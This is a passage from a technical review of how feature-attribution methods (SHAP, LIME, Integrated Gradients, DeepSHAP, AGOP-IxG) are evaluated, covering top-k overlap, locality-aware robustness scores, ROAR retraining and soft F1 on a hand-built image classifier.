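| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The average is 0.16, and the peaks are "dogs" and "ball", so k is 2. A fixed k of 2 would select "dogs" and "chase", but the peak rule skips "chase" because it is next to a higher-scoring word. Dynamic k therefore changes which words are selected as well as how many. On e-SNLI, it selected an average of 4.5 words for SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients.

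The change mainly helped the two methods that had done worst. The table shows how much their agreement with the other methods rose when dynamic k replaced each fixed value:

| Fixed k replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

There was no gain above k = 5. Kamp and colleagues conclude that SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient lose their lead once k can vary, and that the peaks carry information about what matters to readers. The first conclusion supports the case against comparing methods at a single small k. The second is weaker because the gains are small and the lists for Integrated Gradients are longer. In a 21-token sentence, the expected agreement is 0.56 for two random sets of four words and 0.59 for random sets of seven and five words. That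 difference is at least as large as either gain over k = 4, so longer lists alone could explain those gains. The figures are also sums over several pairings, which would make the gain for any one pairing even smaller. The experiment covers only one model and one task.

### An edge that moves by one pixel

In images, top-k overlap can also fall when a feature moves by just one pixel, a shift that a viewer wouldn't see, and the size of the fall depends on the feature's shape. Suppose an explanation highlights a vertical edge one pixel wide and 100 pixels tall, and k is 100. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, none of the old top pixels is in the new set, so the overlap is 0, the same as if the edge had moved to the other side of the image. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels that makes the same one-pixel shift keeps 90 of its 100 pixels, so its overlap is 0.90.

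This matters in research on robustness, which tests whether an explanation stays the same when the input barely changes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that an imperceptible change to an image could greatly alter the attribution map without changing the network's prediction. They and later researchers mostly measured the change by top-k overlap or rank correlation between the two maps. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (AAAI 2024), Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue that these measures penalize small local shifts too heavily. They found that random noise can look as strong as an attack designed to disrupt the explanation when the change is measured by top-k overlap.

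Their alternative counts a pixel as matched if it lies near a top pixel of the other map. Let S be the top k pixels before the change and T the top k after it, and let N_w(S) contain every pixel within w rows and w columns of a pixel in S. The two versions of the score are

$$\frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}$$

With w = 0, both are ordinary top-k overlap. With w = 1, each pixel has a 3-by-3 window, so the edge that moved by one pixel scores 1.00 instead of 0, while the edge that moved across the picture still scores 0. For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's attribution with the average over its window before ranking.

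Ghorbani and colleagues' method was used to attack Integrated Gradients maps on two datasets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). Top-100 overlap fell to about 40%, while one version of the locality-aware score with w = 1 stayed above 90%. For one photograph of a flower, the top-1,000 overlap was 0.14. The two locality-aware scores were 0.25 and 0.37 with w = 1, and 0.40 and 0.62 with w = 2.

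Kamath and colleagues prove that widening the window never lowers the score, so a higher score is not in itself evidence that the old one was unfair. A wider window also raises the overlap expected by chance. For two random sets of 100 pixels on a 28 by 28 pixel digit image, the expected overlap rises from 0.13 to about 0.7 with w = 1. After rescaling for chance, the result on the digits still goes from roughly 0.3 to roughly 0.7, so much of the improvement remains, at least if scattered pixels are a fair model of chance.

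The result on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is less clear. Kamath and colleagues added random noise that nudged every pixel up or down. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a baseline input. One network had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which includes images altered to fool the network. In the last column, they spread out the top pixels by choosing the highest-scoring one, ruling out its neighbours, choosing the next highest, and so on.

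| Training | Method | Top-k overlap | Locality-aware, w = 3 | Locality-aware, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary | DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary | Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial | Plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial | DeepLIFT | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

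The choice of score affects the conclusions. Under ordinary training, the plain gradient is the most stable method on the first two scores and the least stable on the third. Adversarial training makes Integrated Gradients less stable on top-k overlap (0.26 to 0.19) but slightly more stable on the locality-aware score (0.71 to 0.73).

With w = 3, however, each window covers 49 pixels. Assume that k is 1,000, as in Kamath and colleagues' other ImageNet experiments, and that the images have the usual 224 by 224 pixels. If both sets of top pixels were scattered at random, the chance that a pixel has at least one match in its window would be

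$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{50{,}176}\Big)^{49} \approx 0.63$$

or about 0.62 once windows that the border cuts off are taken into account. The chance level for ordinary overlap is 0.02. After rescaling, Integrated Gradients under ordinary training scores 0.25 on both metrics, so the rise from 0.26 to 0.71 could come entirely from the wider window. DeepLIFT still improves, from 0.28 to 0.38, and the plain gradient from 0.37 to 0.44. Real top pixels cluster, so the true chance level may differ, but the raw numbers exaggerate how much of the damage was local. A grid makes the point more bluntly. On such an image, 1,024 evenly spaced pixels have windows that cover everything, and any explanation at all scores 1 against them on one of the two versions.

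Spreading out the pixels raises the chance level further because the windows overlap less. It also changes the explanation. On the flower photograph, it raised the ordinary overlap from 0.14 to 0.22, and one of the locality-aware scores reached 0.95 with w = 2. Kamath and colleagues contrast that 0.95 with the original 0.14, but the two scores are for different sets of pixels.

They also showed people a flower image with two attribution maps, one from the original and one from an altered copy, without saying which was which. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with the locality-aware score and 30% with top-k overlap. An answer counted for the locality-aware score if the person found the maps the same, preferred the altered copy's map, or found the maps different but could relate both to the picture. Only a preference for the original map counted for top-k overlap. The survey suggests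 that many changes in the maps did not bother viewers, but it gives little guidance on how wide the window should be.

That width has to depend on the image. On a digit image, a three-pixel window spans more than a tenth of the image's width, enough to cross a thin stroke. When testing whether a network responds to the inside of a blood vessel or to its wall, a one-pixel shift may be the error the metric is meant to detect.

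### Do the first few features deserve special treatment?

Supporters of top-k overlap can answer that people read only the first few features and that the order of the rest is mostly noise. If that is right, a score of the full ranking gives too much weight to differences nobody will notice.

The text study partly supports this. People highlighted about four words out of 21, so most of a full ranking would cover words they had not highlighted. SHAP and LIME also agreed most clearly at small k, as we would expect if the top of the list is more reliable than the bottom. But the number of highlighted words varied a lot between sentences, and the low-agreement pairs did not become more consistent near the top. For gradient times input, the smallest fixed k gave the worst results. A researcher who chose k = 1 because readers look at the first word would have compared the methods where they disagreed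 most.

The argument from reading habits hardly applies to images, because nobody reads a list of 1,000 pixels. Viewers see patches and outlines and could not say exactly which pixels form them. Restricting the score to the top 2% of pixels also did not remove the noise, since random changes to the photographs cut the overlap for Integrated Gradients to about a quarter.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested more directly whether the first few features are stable. They ran SHAP five times on the same prediction of the same model, varying only the method's random sampling, mainly the choice of 100 data rows that SHAP uses to fill in missing features. They measured the difference between runs in three ways: the straight-line distance between their lists of values, the Jaccard index of their top three features, and a ranking score that gives more weight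 to the top of the list. They compared each measure with a benchmark from randomly generated explanations.

On four tables of lending, income and medical data, the distance between values almost never exceeded its benchmark. For one neural network, the difference between the top-three sets exceeded its own benchmark in 24% to 49% of comparisons. On the largest of the lending datasets, two runs had different leading features 43% of the time, but on the two smallest datasets, the usual leading feature came first in 96% to 97% of runs. Users therefore can't assume that the top of a list is the reliable part.

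The contrast between 0% and 49% partly reflects the benchmarks. For distances, Hwang and colleagues compared the runs with pairs of independent random explanations, each with a fixed total of 0.4, whatever the total in the real explanation. For rankings, they shuffled a common order to varying degrees and used the mildest result as the threshold. The ranking threshold is easier to exceed. Still, the instability plausibly arises because a tiny change reorders features with nearly equal values. Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrate this with two explanations whose values have a Pearson correlation of 1 to machine precision but whose rankings differ sharply. A reader could reasonably ignore the resulting disagreement in top-k overlap, but a bank telling an applicant the three main reasons for a refusal would print different reasons after each run.

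### What later studies measure

Researchers still use very different cut-offs. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) sets k to 40% of all pixels with non-zero attributions. Random maps would overlap by 0.40 at that cut-off, compared with 0.02 for the top 1,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that the choice of a single threshold can reverse the ranking of methods, so it scores maps across all thresholds. Like AUROC, this removes the arbitrary cut-off, but a shifted edge still counts as a miss at every threshold.

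Other robustness studies report several scores or use measures that don't depend on rankings. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) reports top-k overlap, a rank correlation and cosine similarity. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, also worry that ranking scores penalize some changes unfairly, and compare maps by straight-line distance. Their main objection is that small changes to an image can have large effects on the model's output, and an explanation ought to change if the output has changed. In one of their tests, the network misclassified about half of the images altered with noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of 0.06. They therefore train a generator for each picture to produce similar images that keep the predicted class and nearly the same output score.

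With these images, Kiourti and colleagues' robustness score ranked the methods in the same order for well-trained and poorly trained networks. An older score changed the order. On a set of small colour photographs, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the poorly trained one. They also found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but scored lowest on a removal test of faithfulness. A method can easily be robust without being faithful, since one that returned the same map for every picture would be perfectly robust.

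Straight-line distance is also sensitive to small shifts. If both maps have length 1, the one-pixel edge and its shifted copy are √2 = 1.41 apart, the largest possible distance between two maps without negative values. The 10 by 10 patch and its copy are only 0.45 apart. Kiourti and colleagues' formula uses the raw attributions, so dividing all of a method's values by ten would make it look ten times as robust. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, avoids this by scaling each map to length 1. It then adds random noise to the image ten times and reports the largest change in the map relative to the size of the noise.

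Two studies from 2026 keep rankings but soften the cut-off or report it separately. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which concerns models that draw on several linked tables, adds up the differences in rank within the top k. Suppose one explanation ranks features 1, 2 and 3 highest, in that order, and any feature outside the top three counts as fourth. A second explanation that ranks features 1, 2 and 4 highest, in that order, scores 0.83 against the first. A third that ranks features 2, 3 and 4 highest, and so drops the most important feature, scores 0.50. Both have a top-3 overlap of 0.67 with the first.

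*MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations computed from a full dataset with explanations computed from a smaller sample. It reports disagreement over the full ranking separately from disagreement over the top K. The full-ranking measure is based on the share of feature pairs in opposite order, and the top-K measure is based on the Jaccard index. If two explanations ranked twenty features, with the first four in the same order and the other sixteen reversed, full-ranking disagreement would be 120/190, or about 0.63, and top-4 disagreement would be zero. If only the fourth and fifth features changed places, full-ranking disagreement would be 1/190, or about 0.005, and top-4 disagreement would be 0.40.

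For tabular data, Sengupta and colleagues' counterpart to the pixel window is a group version of the Jaccard index, which counts correlated features as one. When two columns are strongly correlated, an explanation may select one of them in one sample and the other in the next. If one explanation selects humidity and the reading from one thermometer, and another selects humidity and the reading from a second thermometer beside the first, the ordinary index is 1/3 and the group index is 1. Sengupta and colleagues group columns whose correlation is at least 0.85 in absolute value, and they repeat the analysis with thresholds down to 0.60. The group index doesn't show which of the two thermometers the model uses, so a user who wants to know whether one of them can be removed still needs the ordinary index.

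## Tabular tasks with twenty features: top-k precision against noise mass

When a table is generated from a known rule, the rule determines which of two correlated columns a correct explanation should pick. A benchmark from May 2026 uses three such tables to compare AGOP-IxG, a new attribution method, with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, input times gradient and LIME. Each table has 5,000 rows and 20 features, and the model sorts the rows into several classes. The class depends on weighted sums in the linear task, on curved functions of a few features in the sparse task, and on features acting in combination in the interaction task. The remaining features are noise.

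The developer of AGOP-IxG trained a small neural network on each table and ran everything four times with different random seeds, so each run had a new table and a new network. The three metrics were top-k precision (the top-k overlap defined earlier), Spearman's correlation and noise mass. All three used absolute values, so they ignored signs.

| Task | Method | Top-k precision | Noise mass (lower is better) |
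|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | LIME | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| Linear | AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| Linear | SHAP | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| Sparse | SHAP | 0.515 | 0.409 |
| Sparse | AGOP-IxG | 0.514 | 0.244 |

LIME has the best top-k precision on the linear task but the worst noise mass of these three methods. On the sparse task, top-k precision does not distinguish SHAP from AGOP-IxG, although SHAP assigns 41% of its attribution to noise features and AGOP-IxG assigns 24%.

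The developer describes the standard deviations across seeds as small and reports that no seed changed the order of the methods. Seed variation matters more for some comparisons than for others because the gaps differ so much in size. If the standard deviation were 0.01, LIME's lead in top-k precision on the linear task would be two standard deviations, and AGOP-IxG's lead over LIME in noise mass would be more than ten. The 0.001 difference between SHAP and AGOP-IxG on the sparse task is a tie regardless of seed variation. Four seeds are also few, since if two methods were equally good, one or the other would still lead in all four runs one time in eight.

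### How AGOP-IxG filters the gradient

AGOP stands for average gradient outer product. For every training row, take the gradient g, here a list of 20 slopes, and multiply each slope by every other to get a 20 by 20 matrix. Averaging these matrices over all n rows gives

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} g^{(s)} g^{(s)\top}$$

The diagonal of M holds each feature's average squared slope, which is large for features that the network responds to across the whole table. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, traces the matrix to theoretical work by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who found that the weights of trained networks line up with it. AGOP-IxG drops the weakest directions of M, those with an eigenvalue of no more than 1% of the largest, and uses the remaining matrix M_K to filter the gradient of the row being explained. It then multiplies by the feature values, as input times gradient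 does:

$$a = x \odot \big(M_K\, g(x)\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists feature by feature. In one of the four seeds, the method kept 2 directions on the linear task, 12 on the sparse task and 19 on the interaction task. On the last of these it dropped almost nothing, so the filter worked mainly by giving strong directions more weight.

For example, suppose there are two features. The slope of feature 1 is always 1, while the slope of feature 2 is +0.2 in half the rows and −0.2 in the other half. M then has 1 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the filter turns the slopes (1, 0.2) into (1, 0.008). If a row with those slopes has feature values 0.1 and 1, input times gradient scores the features 0.1 and 0.2, ranking the erratic feature 2 first. AGOP-IxG scores them 0.1 and 0.008, ranking feature 1 first.

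In this example, the filter only cubes each slope. Cubing lowers noise mass without improving the ranking, as it did for explanation A, so part of AGOP-IxG's lead on noise mass could come from sharper contrast. Contrast is unlikely to explain the whole lead, since AGOP-IxG also had the highest Spearman's correlation on all three tasks. The filter can also correct the ranking, because it acts before the multiplication by feature values.

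The same averaging can hide a feature that matters only in rare cases. If feature 2 had a slope of 1 in one row out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, the filter would shrink it to about 1% of feature 1, even in the one row where both had the same slope. Katakam, who also developed AGOP-IxG, found a similar weakness in related methods when he tested them on small images containing a four-pixel shape. One version weights each pixel's gradient by its typical size over the training set. When the shape stayed in a fixed place, this version put 46% of its attribution on the shape, compared with 37% for Integrated Gradients. When the shape moved and rotated, it put 36% there, compared with 78% for Integrated Gradients. Tabular data favours this kind of method because each feature stays in the same column.

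In the image tests, too, the better method depended on the metric. With the fixed shape, Integrated Gradients' top pixel landed on the shape more often (0.70 against 0.64), but less of its total attribution did. On rendered scenes of solid objects, Katakam reports that the weighted version beat Integrated Gradients by 18% on the overlap between highlighted area and mask (0.129 against 0.109), but a random map scored 0.130.

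### Why LIME finds the features but misjudges their weight

LIME's default version for tables cuts every feature into four bins with equal shares of the data. It generates random rows, notes for each feature whether the random value falls in the same bin as the value to be explained, and fits a weighted sum to those yes-or-no answers. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the coefficients converge to. If the model is itself a weighted sum with weight w_j on feature j, then

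$$\beta_j = w_j \cdot \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b=1}^{p}\big(\mu_{\text{own}} - \mu_b\big)$$

where p is the number of bins, μ_b is the feature's average in bin b, and μ_own is its average in the bin that contains the row's value. For a bell-shaped feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the four averages are about −1.27, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.27. The coefficient is therefore about 0.43 or 1.7 times w_j in size, and never close to zero.

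Suppose the row's value for a relevant feature is 0.01. The feature contributes almost nothing to this prediction, and SHAP gives it 0.01 times w_j, which may be less than it gives some noise feature. LIME's coefficient is over forty times as large. That is far too large, but it keeps the feature in the top k, which raises top-k precision. If the benchmark used the default bins, this could explain much of LIME's lead of 0.114 over SHAP. However, the advantage depends on the number of bins. Garreau and von Luxburg show that with five bins instead of four, the coefficients for a row in the middle of the data fall to nearly zero, whatever the model's weights.

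*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis, includes an experiment where top-k overlap would have missed a similar distortion. The model was 10 times feature 1 minus 10 times feature 2, with eight unused features. LIME identified the two used features, but gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 even though their effects were equally strong. The unused features had small coefficients that varied between runs around a theoretical value of zero.

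Those small coefficients still produce a high noise mass. Suppose that five features matter, each with a coefficient of 1, and that LIME gives the other 15 coefficients that average 0.07 in absolute value. Top-5 precision is 1.00, but noise mass is 1.05/6.05 = 0.17, about what LIME scored on the linear task. The small coefficients add up because there are three times as many noise features as relevant ones.

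LIME's noise mass depends on how many random rows it samples, because the sampling error shrinks with the square root of that number. LIME's documentation gives a default of 5,000 rows, but the benchmark used 1,000, which makes the error about 2.2 times as large. At 5,000 rows, the noise mass in the example would fall from 0.17 to 0.09. LIME also reports at most ten features unless the user asks for more, which would set at least half of the 20 values to zero. The benchmark's figure of 0.172 therefore describes one configuration of LIME, and a slower one that samples more rows might have much less noise mass.

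More sampling would not fix LIME's problem on the two nonlinear tasks, where it falls behind. Its fit is local in name, but by default the weighting is so gentle that distant rows count nearly as much as close ones. With 20 features, the documented default width is 0.75 × √20 = 3.35. By Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, a random row that shares no bin at all with the row being explained still gets exp(−20/(2 × 3.35²)) = 0.41 of the weight of one that shares every bin. If all rows had equal weight, the coefficient would be

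$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(E\big[f \mid x_j \text{ in its own bin}\big] - E[f]\Big)$$

which is the average output when feature j stays in its bin, minus the overall average, times a constant. Take a model that multiplies two features, both averaging zero. Fixing feature 1 near 2 leaves feature 2 free to be positive or negative, so the average output remains zero, and so does the coefficient. LIME then gives both features nothing, even for a row in which both equal 2 and the output is 4.

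The default weighting restores only a little of this. Under the simpler weighting in *Explaining the Explainer*, the fit would be centred 1/(1 + 3.35²), or about 8%, of the way from the average row to the row being explained, so the slope of the product would look about 8% as steep as it is. Sampling noise can easily hide a signal that weak, which lowers top-k precision and raises noise mass. The gradient at the row itself doesn't have this problem.

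### What ties do to Spearman and top-k precision

When only a few features matter, most values in the reference are zero, and those ties affect both ranking metrics. The calculations here are separate from the benchmark's own results.

Suppose that five of the 20 features matter. The other 15 tie at zero and share the average of ranks 6 to 20, which is 13. Few explanations contain exact ties, so a typical one gives those 15 features 15 different ranks. The squared deviations of the ranks from their mean add up to 385 for the reference and 665 for an untied explanation. If the explanation also has the five relevant features on top in the right order, the numerator of Spearman's formula is 385, and the correlation is

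$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{385}{\sqrt{385 \times 665}} = \sqrt{\frac{385}{665}} \approx 0.76$$

An exact copy of the reference scores 1.00. Adding a slightly different amount, around one billionth, to each of the 15 zeros lowers the score to at most 0.76. An explanation that leaves ten of the noise features at exactly zero, as a ten-feature list from LIME might, could reach 0.81. Methods that round small values to zero therefore have an advantage.

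The ties also make Spearman's correlation a much coarser metric than it appears. If an explanation finds the five relevant features but ranks them in reverse order, the numerator falls only from 385 to 365, and the correlation from 0.76 to 0.72. With so few relevant features, AGOP-IxG's lead on this metric mostly reflects how well it keeps noise features out of the top ranks, rather than how well it orders the relevant ones.

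Top-k precision is hard to interpret when k is larger than the number of features that matter. On the interaction task, k is 6, but the score for one of the classes uses only three features. If the reference for that class contains only those three, the software has to fill the other three places in the true top six with features whose value is zero. An explanation that is right except for tiny values on the 17 irrelevant features gets the three relevant ones and matches 3 × 3/17 = 0.53 of the filler features on average. Its precision is (3 + 0.53)/6 = 0.59, while a random explanation averages 0.30. If the reference instead combines the features of all classes, the ceiling could be 1.00, so readers need to know how the developer built the reference to interpret the raw score. Setting k for each class to the number of features that matter for that class would avoid the problem. Noise mass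 does not have this problem, because it stays close to zero when the values on irrelevant features are tiny.

### Noise in the data and noise in the network

The reference comes from the rule that generated the data, which the network only approximates. The developer added random noise to the class scores, which limited accuracy to 92% on the linear task and about 84% on the sparse and interaction tasks. A network trained on such labels can come to depend weakly on columns unrelated to the class.

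SHAP's noise mass of 0.160 on the linear task suggests that the network did respond slightly to the noise columns. The benchmark's version of SHAP passes differences from a set of background rows through the network itself instead of fitting a surrogate to random samples, so sampling error like LIME's is an unlikely cause. If the network did respond to those columns, SHAP's attributions to them were correct, and the metric lowered its score for them. AGOP-IxG suppresses weak and inconsistent slopes, which brings its attributions closer to the rule but could take them further from the network's behavior. That helps a scientist who wants to learn which columns predict the outcome, but an auditor checking whether a lender's model has picked up an irrelevant column would want to see even a weak response to it.

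*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes a check that avoids this ambiguity. The check adds irrelevant sentences to a language model's prompt and measures how much attribution they get, only when the added text contributed nothing to the model's output. A similar filter on the three tables would show whether AGOP-IxG's low noise mass comes from describing the network better.

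### Retraining without the top features

For real data, the benchmark uses ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. Methods that make accuracy fall faster are rated better. The developer applied ROAR to two datasets, Adult Income and Credit Card Default, which involve predicting whether a person earns more than a set amount and whether a customer will miss a payment. Testing five methods at five removal fractions on both datasets, with four seeds each, required training 200 new networks.

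The methods hardly differed, with areas under their accuracy curves within 0.01 of each other (about 1.7% in relative terms). AGOP-IxG came last on Adult. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.004, so the widest gap was not much more than twice the largest standard deviation.

The developer's explanation is that AGOP-IxG is built to explain single rows, whereas ROAR tests one ranking for the whole dataset. This is plausible, and averaging over rows also helps explain why the other methods converge. LIME's sampling errors fall on different noise features in different rows. When absolute values are averaged over hundreds of rows, these errors add roughly the same amount to every noise feature and leave the ranking unchanged. A method can therefore put a lot of weight on noise features in every explanation and still produce a good overall ranking. But the result is equally compatible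 with AGOP-IxG's advantage depending on the generated tables and on a reference that suits its filter.

The two datasets also left little room for ROAR to separate the methods. In the public version of the credit data, about 78% of customers did not default, so always predicting "no default" would be about 78% accurate. The network reached 77.4% with all its features, so it had no useful accuracy to lose unless the developer rebalanced the classes. On Adult, always predicting the lower income would be about 76% accurate, and the network reached 81.5%.

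On Adult, accuracy even rose to about 82% after the top 5% to 10% of features were removed. This happened under every method except LIME, whose ranking came from a sample of only 500 rows. The developer suggests that the new networks switched to correlated columns, which would explain why accuracy did not fall, but not why it rose. Less overfitting with fewer columns seems a better explanation for the half-point gain.

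Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that correlated columns expose a flaw in ROAR. ROAR assumes that a good explanation finds every feature useful for the task, while an attribution describes only those that the existing model uses. If a table lists income twice and the network uses one copy, an explanation that correctly names that copy looks worthless, because the retrained network uses the other.

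They also identify a problem with the signs of attributions. If researchers remove features from the highest attribution down, those with large negative attributions stay in the data, and a new model can learn from them. The tabular benchmark avoids this by ignoring signs, but the duplicate-column problem remains. In Cai and colleagues' own image tests, with 90% of each picture removed, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored worse than random under ROAR. Integrated Gradients ranked first of the three on one dataset and last on another.

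Their alternative keeps the top features, removes the rest, and retrains or adjusts the model, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets under this test. Cai and colleagues treat that result as support for the test because theory predicts it. This reasoning is partly circular, since the test is meant to find out which method is best. Still, the test does not automatically favour Integrated Gradients, which did barely better than random on one large image network. Keeping features also solves the problem of the duplicated income column, because the retrained model needs only one copy, which the explanation has supplied.

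## A hand-built image classifier: F1 with and without signs

On the generated tables, the reference answer came from the rule behind the data, so a correct attribution could look wrong if the network had learned to use a noise column. Zhang, Li and colleagues avoid this problem in *AttributionLab* (a 2023 workshop paper, revised in 2024) by setting every weight of an image network by hand. They score positive and negative evidence separately and check three removal scores against the known answer.

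### Planted features that a network ignores

Zhang and colleagues base their case against trained networks on a small experiment. They drew one image for each of two classes. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The second had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. A network trained on these two images reached 100% accuracy. They then split each image in two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge images correctly but only one of the two central images, which is no better than guessing.

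They conclude that the network ignored the central objects completely. If so, a correct attribution would highlight only the edge object. If that object made up a fifth of the marked pixels, the attribution would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 against the full mask, for an F1 of 0.33.

The conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose a network adds 3 points for the first class's edge object and 1 for its central object, subtracts the same amounts for the second class's objects, then subtracts 2 from the total and chooses the first class if the result is positive. This network would produce the same test results, although the central objects do affect its score. The experiment therefore shows only that the central objects could not decide the class alone. Two training images also cannot show how often networks skip features in larger datasets. Still, a mask that marks both objects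 equally would misdescribe either network, and perfect accuracy would not reveal the error.

Zhou and colleagues' relabelling procedure only partly solves this, because a network that has to use a watermark may still use just one corner of it. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument and pairs its generated tables with hand-set networks that have perfect accuracy.

### A network that counts colours

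Each image in the main test has a very dark grey background, with red, green and blue values of 20 out of 255. Each image also contains four patches (triangles, squares or circles), each with its own colour. About half the pixels in every patch, chosen at random, keep the background colour. The network has to identify the patch colour with the most pixels.

Its first layers check every pixel for each of the four colours. They do so with ReLU, a standard operation that turns negative numbers into zero. For whole numbers, the function

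$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting "greater than 5" from "greater than 4" leaves 1 only when x is 5. A colour detector adds three such checks, for red, green and blue, and subtracts 2, so it gives 1 only if all three values match. The next layers add up the detections for each colour. Their weights look irregular, like those of a trained network, but multiply out so that every pixel adds exactly 1 to its colour's count. A last step, softmax, turns the four counts into probabilities that add up to 1.

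Each pixel of the winning colour adds the same amount to the winning count, so the reference gives all of them +1. Pixels of the other three colours add to a competing count and get −1, and background pixels get 0. This signed mask records the direction of each effect but gives every relevant pixel the same magnitude.

### Precision and recall without a cut-off

Most attribution maps have continuous values, so Zhang and colleagues weight each pixel by its attribution instead of choosing which pixels count as highlighted. With a_j for the attribution of pixel j and g_j for its reference value, soft precision, recall and F1 are

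$$P = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j| + \sum_j |g_j|}$$

Soft precision is 1 minus noise mass. Soft recall is the average strength of the map on the relevant pixels. Before computing either, the researchers divide positive attributions by the largest positive value and negative ones by the size of the largest negative value. They then calculate three F1 scores: positive attributions against the +1 pixels, negative attributions against the −1 pixels, and all attributions against all coloured pixels, ignoring signs.

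A four-pixel example shows how this differs from F1 with a cut-off. Pixels 1 and 2 have the winning colour, pixel 3 has a rival colour and pixel 4 is background. The cut-off version highlights the three pixels with the largest absolute values.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | F1, top three | Soft F1, signs ignored | Soft F1, positive | Soft F1, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
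| Reference | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Map W | +1.0 | +0.11 | −1.0 | +0.10 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Map X | +1.0 | +0.10 | −1.0 | +0.11 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Map Y | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.9 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Map Z | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Maps W and X are almost identical and get almost the same soft F1, but the cut-off version drops from 1.00 to 0.67 because two faint pixels change places. Map Y puts nearly full weight on the background pixel, which lowers only the soft scores. Map Z has every sign wrong, which only the separate positive and negative scores detect.

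A map passes if its F1 is at least 0.5. A map with perfect precision reaches this when the average relevant pixel is at least a third as strong as the strongest one, so a single extreme value can make an otherwise good map fail. A map that gives every pixel the same value has a recall of 1 and passes if at least a third of the pixels are relevant. The random speckle in the patches also limits the score. A map that fills the winning patch exactly, including the background specks, has a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its positive F1 is only 0.67.

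### Which methods pass

DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by tracing differences from a baseline through the network's layers. It passes when signs are ignored, but fails when positive and negative pixels are scored separately. Neighbouring pixels of the same colour often get opposite signs, although they do exactly the same thing. Zhang and colleagues suggest using DeepSHAP to find relevant pixels and ignoring their signs.

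A software fault may explain part of this failure. Lee and colleagues built a classifier in which some features add the same amount to every class score, so that softmax cancels them out. DeepLIFT, from which DeepSHAP derives, should give those features no attribution. The version in Captum, a popular code library, had an average error of 62.9 on this task, where 0 is perfect. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalization step that Captum applied to the softmax outputs instead of the raw class scores. Applying the step to the raw scores reduced the error to 0. If *AttributionLab* used the same code, this could help explain the wrong signs, because its DeepSHAP maps also explain the output after softmax. DeepSHAP did nearly perfectly on a second hand-built network that has no softmax, though that network also has no negative pixels. The fault had little effect on trained classifiers,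 where the error was only 0.002.

Integrated Gradients and occlusion pass only when their baseline is the true background colour. The usual baseline, black, looks almost the same as the dark grey background, but Integrated Gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, and every background pixel is 20 away from black in each colour channel. With the true background colour as the baseline, that distance is zero, so background pixels get zero attribution whatever the network does, which guarantees a precision of 1. The large improvement therefore comes partly from the formula, because the pixels marked as irrelevant are exactly the ones that equal the baseline. Even with the right colour, occlusion doesn't reach a good score, because it covers 5 by 5 pixels at a time. Inside a patch, about half of those pixels are background specks, which also receive some of the attribution.

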